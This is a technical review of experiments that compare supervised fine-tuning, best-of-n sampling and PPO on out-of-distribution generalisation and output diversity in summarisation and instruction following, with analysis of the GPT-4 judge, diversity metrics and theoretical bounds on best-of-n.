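PPO still beat the SFT model it started from, so the updates improved the summaries, but less than best-of-16 did. This may be because PPO optimised the reward less strongly. Kirk and colleagues saved compute by freezing most layers and using one network for both the policy and the value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. OpenAI had used two networks and started the value function from the reward model. Freezing layers also weakened the SFT and reward models that best-of-16 relies on, but sharing a network affected only PPO.

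PPO could instead have optimised too strongly and learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In that case, a stronger KL penalty should have helped, but performance generally fell when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.5 and 1.0. A more direct check would be to score the test outputs of PPO and best-of-n with the reward model they share. Lower scores for PPO would suggest weak optimisation, while higher scores despite less favourable GPT-4 evaluations would suggest overoptimisation.

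Best-of-16 also has an advantage unrelated to training, because it samples sixteen outputs for each test input and uses the reward model to choose one. A negative share can therefore reflect extra computation at test time. For all these reasons, the summarisation result is not a general estimate of PPO's contribution, but it does show that a policy can outperform PPO on unfamiliar inputs without reinforcement learning.

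### The same comparison across model sizes

Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time they created the unfamiliar inputs by splitting the Reddit data in three ways:

- by length, training on posts shorter than 245 words and testing on longer ones;
- by sentiment, training on the more negative half of the posts and testing on the more positive half;
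- by forum, training on posts from r/relationships, which make up about 60% of the data, and testing on posts from elsewhere.

Best-of-n used 64 samples here instead of 16. The judge was a separate reward model, which the researchers trained on comparisons from the whole dataset and did not use for PPO training or best-of-n selection.

At the two smallest sizes, the reward models used for selection were no more accurate than chance, scoring 48.2% at 125 million parameters and 49.8% at 350 million. Best-of-64 began to improve on SFT only above 350 million parameters, which confirms that drawing many samples does not help by itself and that the gain depends on information in the reward model. A little information was enough, since best-of-64 already beat SFT at 1.3 billion parameters, where the reward model was only 53.8% accurate.

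PPO did better than best-of-64 at the middle model sizes, but best-of-64 did better above 2.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, best-of-64 performed best on the unfamiliar half of all three splits, followed by PPO and then SFT, the same order as in the LLaMA experiment. Kirk and colleagues conclude that their results hold across base models and evaluation methods.

The agreement is encouraging, but "above 2.7 billion" refers to a single model size, and PPO received less tuning at that size. Because of the cost, the researchers ran PPO with only one learning rate for several combinations of split and size among the two largest models. Where they tried several learning rates, the results varied little, so they do not expect the limited tuning to matter.

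The judge is a bigger concern. The main text describes it as a LLaMA model, but the appendix describes it as the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. If the appendix is right, then at the largest size the judge and the reward model used for selection started from the same weights and learned from overlapping data. They probably share some mistakes, so outputs chosen for their high reward-model scores would tend to get undeservedly high scores from the judge. That would favour best-of-64 and PPO over SFT, and between those two, whichever optimised the score harder. The judge's different random seed and larger training set reduce this problem but do not remove it.

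The splits are also fairly mild tests, since SFT models had almost no gap on the sentiment and forum splits and only the length split was clearly harder. On the judge's score, best-of-64 generalised better than PPO, and PPO better than SFT, whereas the three gaps had been similar in the LLaMA experiment. PPO's gap shrank more clearly with model size than the SFT gap did, which Kirk and colleagues see as partly justifying the use of RLHF on very large models. Raising $n$ from 2 to 32 improved the scores. It also widened the gap in small models, but not in large ones.

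### How far GPT-4's judgements can be trusted

The LLaMA results depend on GPT-4's judgements, which Kirk and colleagues checked in two ways. They first had GPT-4 choose between summaries that people had already compared. It agreed with the human choice 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news articles. People agree with one another at almost the same rates, so GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for another human labeller on such pairs.

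Two labellers then compared SFT and PPO summaries from the experiment itself with the reference summaries, for 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won and the generalisation gaps calculated from those shares.

| | GPT-4: Reddit | GPT-4: news | GPT-4: gap | People: Reddit | People: news | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 24% | 16 | 48% | 30% | 18 |
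| SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 | 40% | 30% | 10 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgements agree well with people's. But on news articles, GPT-4's choices put PPO far ahead of SFT, while the labellers saw no difference. The labellers preferred PPO only on Reddit posts, where GPT-4's choices put the two policies level. As a result, the generalisation gap is larger for SFT when measured by GPT-4's choices, but larger for PPO when measured by the labellers' choices.

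The agreement rate on individual comparisons overstates how well GPT-4 predicts the labellers' choices. For SFT summaries of news articles, GPT-4 matched the labellers 72% of the time. The labellers preferred the reference in 70% of these comparisons, so always picking the reference would have matched them almost as often.

The sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong. Its preference for PPO on news articles rests on six wins for PPO and two for SFT. Even if SFT won only on articles where PPO also won, that leaves four articles that all favour PPO, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The labellers' tie is just as uncertain, because with 25 articles a real difference of 15 points in either direction could easily look like a tie.

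GPT-4's judgements are the only evidence that PPO beats SFT on news articles, though the human check does not refute this. The claim that best-of-16 beats PPO has even less support, because the labellers saw no best-of-16 outputs. The full test used many more inputs, so GPT-4's ordering is less likely to be due to chance. But more inputs cannot correct for a systematic preference in GPT-4, such as a dislike of something in the SFT model's news summaries that people don't mind.

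The check has less bearing on instruction following, which had the stronger OOD result. For that task, Kirk and colleagues relied on earlier validation of the AlpacaEval judge against human labellers and did no check of their own. Some of PPO's lead would come from length if GPT-4 favours long answers. Kirk and colleagues mention that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, and Janiak and colleagues found this tendency to be strong in AlpacaFarm's PPO model, which the experiment used.

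### Replications with other judges and newer models

Janiak and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They started from the same AlpacaFarm SFT model, built on LLaMA-7B, and compared it with best-of-16 and PPO on the same instruction-following test sets, adding Reddit summarisation as another OOD test. They trained a new reward model and a new PPO model, both on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. Llama-3.1-70B judged the outputs, rating qualities such as accuracy and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference. It agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, but this was measured on outputs from four larger models, not from the models in the experiment.

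The clearest differences were in safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each policy answered harmfully, with sampling at temperature 1.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF (in-distribution) | BeaverTails (OOD) | DataAdvisor (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-16's share of PPO's improvement | 80% | 32% | 19% |

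Best-of-n sampling achieved most of what PPO did on familiar requests, but much less of it on the unfamiliar sets. On news articles, by contrast, best-of-n kept its full advantage over SFT.

At least part of this is due to the SFT model, which AlpacaFarm had trained on instructions without safety data. On DataAdvisor it gave a safe answer less than 9% of the time. If that rate were the same for every request, sixteen samples would include at least one safe answer for 77% of requests, and a perfect selector would respond harmfully to only 23%. Best-of-16 responded harmfully to 74%. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few requests, leaving none to select for the others, or the reward model often scored harmful answers above safe ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.1, which makes the sixteen samples more alike, raised the harmful response rate to 88%, so too little variety among the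 samples was probably part of the problem.

PPO training included safety requests that were not in the SFT data, which may explain some of PPO's improvement on these sets. Subtracting the best-of-n score from the PPO score would still attribute most of the improvement to the optimiser. The comparison would be fairer if all three conditions started from an SFT model with safety training.

The paper's results conflict on whether PPO is the most or least accurate of the three methods. On Sequential Instructions at temperature 0.1, SFT matched or beat the reference answer 75.8% of the time and best-of-16 did so 79.5% of the time. One table gives 74.5% for PPO, which would make it the worst of the three, but another gives an error rate that corresponds to 84.2%, which would make it the best.

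On Reddit summarisation, the best method depended on the quality being measured. At temperature 1, an automatic checker found no unsupported claims in 88% of best-of-16 summaries, compared with 81% for PPO and 76% for SFT. However, only 12% of best-of-16 summaries were at least as concise as the reference, compared with about 53% for each of the other two methods. A single preference score, like the one in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, would combine these differences.

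Karouzos and colleagues did not test best-of-n, so their experiment can show whether reinforcement learning beats SFT on unfamiliar inputs but not why. They used PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO scored only slightly higher than the SFT model on Reddit posts (63% against 60%), but much higher on news articles (59% against 36%). This is much stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than the 2023 summarisation result.

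The case is weaker with OLMo-3-7B.

| OLMo-3-7B | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| PPO | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

Reinforcement learning still scores higher than SFT on news articles, but only by a few points, and its gaps are larger. In these newer models, as in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the higher OOD score is easier to reproduce than a smaller gap. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against people on a question-answering task, where it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. They did not directly check its judgements of summaries against people's.

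Two papers from 2025 disagree about how much SFT itself causes poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes PPO with a reward derived from the SFT model, so that training needs no human comparisons. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, this method beat longer SFT on two tests of instruction following and one of school mathematics, but longer SFT did better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper attributes the overall result to overfitting in prolonged SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT generalises better than its reputation suggests, based on experiments across several domains and base models. If that is right, PPO's advantage over SFT in any one experiment depends partly on how well the researchers trained the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues tested only one SFT recipe for each task with LLaMA.

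## Output diversity in the same comparison

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much each policy's outputs vary, concentrating on summarisation, where the results were clearest. PPO's summaries of the same Reddit post were far more alike than the SFT model's, while its summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. The paper reports best-of-n diversity scores only for summaries of different posts, so there is no best-of-n control for the larger loss of diversity among summaries of the same post.

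### Three measures of variety

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity with three metrics, which cover wording, content and logic. Each metric gives a set of outputs a higher score when the outputs vary more. Earlier work had found that all three match people's judgements of diversity well.

The metric for wording is expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. A simple measure of variety is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number, but this penalises long outputs, because any text reuses more of its words as it goes on. EAD divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random text of the same length would contain:

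$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - (1 - 1/V)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams in the set, $C$ is the total number and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random words include about 95 different ones, and 1,000 random words include about 632. The simple ratio falls from 95% to 63%, while EAD is 1 in both cases. Kirk and colleagues averaged the score over $n$ from 1 to 5.

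Paraphrases and gibberish would both score well on EAD. For example, "My boyfriend lied about his job" and "the man I'm dating wasn't honest about his work" score well together because they share few words, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

For content, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For $K$ outputs with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is one minus the average similarity:

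$$1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This metric can detect that the two sentences about the boyfriend are near-duplicates. It is worse at detecting differences that leave the subject unchanged, such as whether a summary sounds angry or resigned.

The metric for logical diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of outputs scores higher when it contains more contradictions and fewer entailments. The researchers ran the model on sentences sampled from the outputs, rather than on whole outputs, because it was trained on short texts.

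A high NLI score may not be desirable in summarisation. If one summary of a post says the couple broke up and another says they are still together, at least one is wrong. A policy that makes fewer mistakes could therefore get a lower diversity score.

None of the three metrics captures the structure of longer texts, and stories can differ in their words and subjects yet all begin the same way. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arcs of stories and the types of openings they use, and finds that variety in both collapses even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

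### Variety within one input and across many

Kirk and colleagues took 500 inputs from the test set and sampled 16 outputs for each at temperature 1. Write $y_{i,j}$ for output $j$ to input $i$, and $D$ for any of the three metrics. With $N = 500$ and $K = 16$, the two kinds of diversity are

$$\text{Per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}\}\big)$$

$$\text{Across-input diversity} = D\big(\{y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \dots, y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

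Per-input diversity measures how much sixteen summaries of the same post differ from one another, averaged over 500 posts. Across-input diversity measures how much the first summaries of those 500 posts differ from one another.

Across-input diversity uses only one output per post, so it cannot detect a loss of variety among summaries of the same post. Suppose a policy drew one summary of each post from the SFT model and returned that summary every time. Its per-input diversity would be at the minimum, but its across-input diversity would on average match the SFT model's. Only someone who asked for more than one summary of the same post would notice the repetition.

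The opposite failure is a policy that ignores the post and picks at random from a few dozen stock stories. Sixteen outputs for one post would then be fairly varied, but 500 outputs for different posts would contain many repeats. The over-trained OpenAI policy whose stories ended in wedding parties had lost variety across inputs, whereas a model that answers 97 whenever someone asks for a random number has lost variety among its outputs for a single input.

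### Sixteen summaries of the same post

For LLaMA 7B, PPO had much lower per-input diversity than SFT on EAD and Sentence-BERT, but the two did not differ meaningfully on NLI. Kirk and colleagues published exact figures for the OPT models, averaged over the three ways of splitting the Reddit data.

| Per-input diversity | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, SFT | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
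| EAD, PPO | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Sentence-BERT, SFT | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sentence-BERT, PPO | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| NLI, SFT | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| NLI, PPO | −1.08 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −1.07 | −1.54 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD score of about 1/16, or 0.06, because they would contain the distinct phrases of only one summary but have the total length of sixteen. The denominator is close to that total length because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than sixteen short summaries contain. The largest PPO model scored 0.07, and its summaries of the same post had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.94, so even at temperature 1 it was writing nearly the same summary sixteen times. The smaller PPO models produced about as many different phrases as two or three entirely distinct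 summaries would contain, and the SFT models about as many as thirteen.

LLaMA seems to have lost much less diversity. Its scores appear only in charts, but on a plot of all the LLaMA policies, the axis labels run from 0.4 to 0.8 for per-input EAD and from 0.3 to 0.4 for Sentence-BERT. If the points fill those axes, the summaries from LLaMA's PPO model still varied a good deal, and the OPT figures are a poor guide to how much PPO usually reduces diversity. The NLI scores lie around 0.9 for LLaMA and between −1.54 and 0.38 for OPT, so they are evidently on different scales and can't be compared between the two experiments.

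In the two smallest OPT sizes, 125 and 350 million parameters, the reward models predicted human preferences no better than chance, yet PPO reduced per-input diversity about as much as it did at 1.3 and 2.7 billion. So the loss of diversity does not depend on the reward model having learned what people like. The reward model could still have contributed, because a model that can't predict preferences can consistently give higher scores to some irrelevant feature, such as a stock phrase, and PPO would train the policy to produce that feature.

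### The missing best-of-n condition

Best-of-n would help to separate these possibilities, but the main chart of per-input diversity and the OPT table cover only PPO and SFT. The plot with the axis labels lists best-of-n in its legend and has panels for both kinds of diversity. However, Kirk and colleagues give no per-input score for best-of-n in their text or tables. It would also be unclear which sampling temperature such a score referred to.

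The experiment therefore cannot show how much of its largest loss of diversity is due to the reward model and how much to the optimiser. The across-input score for best-of-n cannot show this either, because a policy can keep all its variety across posts while losing it within each one. Kirk and colleagues accordingly refer only to across-input diversity when they argue that the reward model cannot fully explain PPO's loss.

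The mathematics of selection gives part of the answer without an experiment. Take any group of near-identical summaries, and let $p$ be the probability that the SFT model writes one of them. Best-of-n can output a member of the group only if at least one of its $n$ candidates belongs to it, so it does so with probability at most

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Best-of-64, the version used with OPT, can give essentially the same summary 95% of the time only if the SFT model already writes that summary at least 4.6% of the time. For best-of-16, the SFT model would have to write it at least 17% of the time. Both rates are implausibly high for free-form text. A particular thirty-word summary reaches 4.6% only if the model gives each successive word a probability of about 90%, and sixteen summaries from the OPT SFT models had far too little wording in common for that to be typical. Selection with $n = 64$ could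 therefore hardly have produced the near-verbatim repetition found in the largest PPO model's summaries.

The same bound still allows a large loss of variety in content or style. Suppose 20% of the SFT model's summaries end by asking for advice, and the reward model scores all of these above the rest. Best-of-16 would then output a summary that asks for advice 97% of the time. The wording could still differ between summaries, so EAD might barely change even though nearly all of them asked for advice. Measurement is needed to determine how much of PPO's drop in the Sentence-BERT score comes from preferences like this.

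### What the measurement would cost

At 256 samples per post for best-of-16, filling the gap would be expensive.

| Measurement on 500 posts | Samples per post | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SFT or PPO, per-input | 16 | 8,000 |
| Best-of-16, across-input | 16 | 8,000 |
| Best-of-16, per-input | 256 | 128,000 |
| Best-of-64, per-input | 1,024 | 512,000 |

Measuring the diversity of best-of-16 across inputs takes no more samples than measuring that of the SFT model within inputs. Fully measuring best-of-16 within inputs for OPT, with five model sizes and three data splits, would take about 7.7 million samples, and the reward model would have to score every one. That may be why only the across-input results include best-of-16, but the only reason Kirk and colleagues give is that they focused on PPO and SFT because developers rarely use best-of-n in practice.

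Measuring the diversity of best-of-n outputs would take much less compute if samples were reused. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image generators. Bhatnagar generates one pool of images per prompt and calculates the average accuracy of best-of-n over all subsets of size $n$, instead of drawing new images for every trial. He measures accuracy, not diversity, but the same method works for any metric that averages over pairs of outputs.

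For diversity, the trick is to use two subsets at a time. Rank a pool of $m$ samples from worst to best by reward-model score, and imagine drawing two random groups of $n$ that do not overlap. Assuming no ties, the probability that samples $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, are the best of their respective groups is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{2\binom{i-1}{n-1}\binom{j-n-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}\binom{m-n}{n}}$$

The first binomial coefficient in the numerator counts the ways to fill the group that $i$ wins, using samples ranked below $i$. The second counts the ways to fill the group that $j$ wins, using the remaining samples ranked below $j$. The factor of 2 is needed because either group can have the higher winner. Summing the dissimilarities of all pairs, each weighted by $w_{ij}$, gives an unbiased estimate of how much two best-of-n outputs differ.

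The pool needs at least $2n$ samples. With 64 samples per post, the best-of-16 measurement would take 32,000 samples instead of 128,000. A few top-ranked samples would dominate the estimate for any one post, but averaging over 500 posts would remove much of that noise. The pooled estimate works directly for Sentence-BERT. EAD depends on the whole set of sixteen outputs, so researchers would have to calculate it on pairs and compare it with SFT and PPO scores calculated the same way.

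Another shortcut is to train a model to imitate best-of-n, as Gui and colleagues did, so that sixteen outputs take only sixteen samples. But this training involves further weight updates, which the control is supposed to exclude, and the model's diversity would depend on how well the imitation worked. RAFT, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares with PPO, is an even looser substitute for best-of-n. It repeatedly fine-tunes a policy on the best of $k$ samples, and when those samples come from the current policy, selection compounds from one round to the next.

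Readers can also easily mistake the variety of the candidates for the variety of the selected outputs. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes GEM, a fine-tuning method intended to keep outputs more varied than ordinary SFT does. In one test, a model generated 32 responses to each of 805 questions, and a reward model chose the best. GEM gave more varied responses, measured by how little their wording overlapped, and matched ordinary SFT's best-of-n performance with about half as many samples. The variety measure apparently covers all 32 candidates, so it describes the responses before selection. Measuring the variety of the selected outputs would require repeating the whole procedure several times for the same question and comparing the responses chosen each time.

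### Summaries of different posts

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity across posts for SFT, best-of-16 and PPO. For LLaMA, best-of-16's diversity was similar to or higher than SFT's on EAD and Sentence-BERT, while PPO's was slightly lower. They conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of diversity. They believe their result is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF in particular causes mode collapse across inputs.

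PPO might still have amplified a preference too weak to detect under best-of-16. The effect is also very small. The axis labels on the plot of all the LLaMA policies run from 0.85 to 0.87 for across-input EAD and from 0.75 to 0.77 for Sentence-BERT. "Mode collapse" is a strong term for a difference of a few hundredths, which is nothing like the loss of diversity in a policy that ends every story at a wedding.

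Kirk and colleagues say that the OPT models show the same trends at every size. Their figures support this only in part.

| Across-input diversity | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, SFT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sentence-BERT, best-of-64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sentence-BERT, PPO | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average of three metrics, SFT | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
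| Average of three metrics, best-of-64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average of three metrics, PPO | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The 125-million-parameter models fit the LLaMA conclusion best. PPO's average diversity score was 0.18 below SFT's and best-of-64's was 0.01 below, so by subtraction the optimiser accounts for nearly all of the loss. PPO's deficit shrinks as the models get larger. At 6.7 billion parameters, PPO matches SFT on all three metrics, and best-of-64 is the least diverse policy. Taken literally, the subtraction would mean that selection by the reward model lowered diversity by 0.02 and the optimiser raised it by the same amount.

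A difference of 0.02 is weak evidence, since the figures are given to only two decimal places and the table has no margins of error. Still, best-of-64 scores below SFT on every metric at every size, which would be odd if selection had no effect on variety across posts. LLaMA's best-of-16 shows no such loss, possibly because choosing among 16 candidates is weaker selection than choosing among 64.

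LLaMA's PPO model lost some across-input diversity and the largest OPT model did not, even though the two are about the same size, so model size alone does not explain the difference. They also have different base models and training data, and each result may depend on the details of a particular PPO run. The evidence that RLHF causes collapse across inputs is therefore a small drop in LLaMA and results from OPT models that were mostly much smaller.

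The largest OPT model lost the most variety within posts. It gave nearly the same summary each time it was run on a given post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. It therefore behaved much like the hypothetical policy that samples one SFT summary for each post and always returns it.

### Length and temperature

Differences in summary length can look like differences in diversity. EAD corrects for length, but only roughly, because real text repeats common words more than its formula assumes. The Sentence-BERT score does not correct for length. A longer summary usually includes more details from its post, which could make summaries of different posts easier to tell apart and summaries of the same post more alike.

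Summary length could matter for the LLaMA result. In Janiak and colleagues' experiment, best-of-16 summaries were much less concise than those from SFT or PPO. If Kirk and colleagues' reward model also scored longer summaries higher, the extra detail may have raised best-of-16's across-input score and hidden a small loss of diversity caused by selection. Comparing only summaries of similar length would test this.

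Temperature probably works in the other direction. If the best-of-16 candidates were sampled at 0.7 and the SFT outputs at 1, best-of-16 started with less varied candidates. It was still at least as diverse as SFT across posts, so matching the temperatures would, if anything, strengthen the case that the reward model was not responsible for PPO's drop. A per-input comparison would need SFT outputs at both temperatures, because otherwise the effect of the lower temperature would be counted as an effect of the reward model.

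### Why instruction following showed no difference

Kirk and colleagues also applied the metrics to the instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences. They suspect this is because the metrics are suited to outputs of about a sentence, while answers to instructions are generally much longer. RLHF models also give longer answers than the other models, which further confounds the comparison.

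The explanation is plausible because two long answers about photosynthesis will get similar Sentence-BERT vectors whether or not they use the same examples in the same order. Most pairs of sentences taken from the two answers will also neither entail nor contradict each other. PPO may therefore have reduced the variety of the answers even if these metrics show no difference.

Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but their evidence for the two sides comes from different tasks. Their best evidence that PPO generalises better comes from instruction following, where they found no loss of diversity. Their evidence that PPO reduces diversity comes from summarisation, where its generalisation gap was no smaller than SFT's. Within summarisation, the trade-off is between diversity and a higher GPT-4 score. They also point out that a summarisation system needs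 varied outputs less than a chatbot does, so the clearest loss of diversity occurred in a task where it matters less.

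## Using the reward model at test time or during training

Best-of-n and PPO can fail on unfamiliar inputs for different reasons, because only best-of-n uses the reward model at test time. To summarise a news article well, best-of-16 needs an SFT model that still writes some good summaries and a reward model that can still identify them. For PPO, what the policy learned from scores on Reddit posts must also work on news, but the reward model doesn't need to be able to judge the resulting summaries.

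### When the reward model or the policy fails to generalise

In an invented example, best-of-n and PPO do equally well on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the SFT model scores 20%, and each method adds 20 points if it works there. The last two columns show the results of the usual subtraction.

| Reward model on new inputs | PPO policy on new inputs | Best-of-n | PPO | Credited to reward model | Credited to optimiser |
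|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Transfers | 40% | 40% | +20 | 0 |
| Holds up | Does not transfer | 40% | 20% | +20 | −20 |
| Fails | Transfers | 20% | 40% | 0 | +20 |
| Fails | Does not transfer | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

If best-of-n sampling and the RL-trained model both perform well on the test inputs, equal scores show that selection alone was enough. If both perform poorly, the comparison shows only that neither way of using the reward model helps on those inputs.

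The mixed cases are easier to misread. When the reward model stays accurate on new inputs but the policy's training does not transfer to them, the optimiser's share is negative. This happens because the weight updates taught the policy something that is useless on those inputs, though it can look as if they did damage. A developer could recover the loss by running the reward model at test time.

When the reward model fails on new inputs but the policy transfers to them, the subtraction assigns the whole gain to the optimiser, even though the policy learned all of it from the reward model's scores on familiar inputs. For example, a reward model that cannot judge news summaries may still have taught the policy to leave out irrelevant detail when summarising Reddit posts, which also helps with news.

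"Fails" here means that the reward model ranks samples no better than chance. Picking at random from sixteen samples is the same as drawing one, so best-of-n would score the same as the SFT model. A reward model that consistently ranked worse samples higher would push the score below that.

Most failures are partial, and best-of-2 shows how much they cost. The better of two responses beats a third with probability 2/3, and the worse of the two beats it with probability 1/3. If the reward model picks the better one with probability $a$, best-of-2 beats a fresh SFT response with probability

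$$\frac{2}{3}a + \frac{1}{3}(1-a) = \frac{1+a}{3}.$$

Kirk and colleagues' accuracies of 75.8% on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles give rough estimates of 58.6% and 57.2%, which suggest that the reward model held up on news. PPO also kept its lead over SFT on news, at least by GPT-4's judgement, so their summarisation result looks like the case in which both the reward model and the PPO policy generalise.

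On Sequential Instructions, however, best-of-16's performance dropped more than PPO's. Perhaps the reward model was poor at judging answers to instructions with several parts. The SFT model may also have seldom written a good answer to such an instruction, which the table doesn't show. In that case, even a perfect reward model would have had few good answers to choose from.

### Coverage

The starting model's coverage is the probability it gives to good outputs. If a single sample is good with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ samples is good with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$, the same formula as for near-identical summaries.

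| Chance that one sample is good | n = 16 | n = 128 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 10% |

These are upper limits on how well best-of-n can do, since the reward model still has to give the good sample the highest score. If an answer has probability $p$ of appearing in each sample, it takes about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, or about 3,000 samples for an answer that comes up once in a thousand.

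Models with the same average success rate can have very different coverage. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good. If every prompt has a 10% success rate, best-of-16 with a perfect selector succeeds on 81% of prompts. If the model always succeeds on one prompt in ten and never on the others, best-of-16 succeeds on 10%, the same as a single sample.

PPO is less constrained by the SFT model than best-of-n is. On a single prompt, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective also gives zero probability to anything the SFT model never writes, but it can multiply the probability of a rare response by far more than $n$, the limit for best-of-n. PPO also updates one set of weights for all prompts, so reinforcing successes on easy prompts can improve the policy on hard ones where the SFT model almost never succeeded. Best-of-n can't do this because it selects responses for each prompt separately.

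### How many samples an imperfect reward model can handle

Drawing more samples improves coverage, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good response. Best-of-n then selects a bad response 1.6% of the time with 16 samples and 64% of the time with 1,024.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. They measure how far the average true reward of a method falls short of that of some better target policy $\pi^*$. The coverage coefficient describes how far the target is from the starting model:

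$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

Suppose the target policy is the starting model restricted to its good answers. If good answers make up a share $p$ of the starting model's output, then $C = 1/p$. For example, a model that gives a good answer once in a hundred tries has $C = 100$.

The other quantity in the analysis is $\varepsilon$, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall of best-of-n by

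$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term falls because drawing more samples makes a good response more likely. The second grows because a small average error still allows large errors on rare responses. If a response comes up once in $n$ draws, the reward model can overrate it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ and still have a mean squared error of only $\varepsilon^2$. With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression is 0.30 at 100 samples, 0.24 at 250, 0.34 at 1,000, and 1 at 10,000, which is the entire range of the reward.

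The same paper proves that for any selection method there are cases in which the shortfall is at least $\tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, however many samples the method uses. Poor coverage therefore increases the shortfall caused by the reward model's errors, and no selection method avoids this. Best-of-n can do even worse, because its worst-case shortfall shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of $n$, while the best possible rate is $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n reaches that rate if no response is much more probable under the target policy than under the starting model, as when the target merely drops the wrong answers.

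Huang and colleagues propose another selection rule, which multiplies a response's original probability by an amount that increases linearly with its score above a cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the rule favours high scores, so extra samples make the selection more exact without strengthening this effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the new rule's accuracy did not decline.

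Sriraman and Block, who prove that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, dispute this analysis's use of squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. They instead measure how often the reward model and people's true preferences disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They also read Huang and colleagues' experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n once $n$ is tuned, and prove that the rival rule can do arbitrarily worse by win rate.

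The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns average reward and the other win rate. Win rate is the closer match to Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which scored policies by GPT-4's preferences. In both papers, however, best-of-n needs adequate coverage, and too large an $n$ makes it exploit the reward model's mistakes. The bad response in the example above affects only about 0.2% of pairs, so a test of pairwise accuracy would hardly detect it. Sriraman and Block therefore propose their own variant, which penalises responses that have become much more probable than under the starting model, and prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ increases.

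### A measured case from image generation

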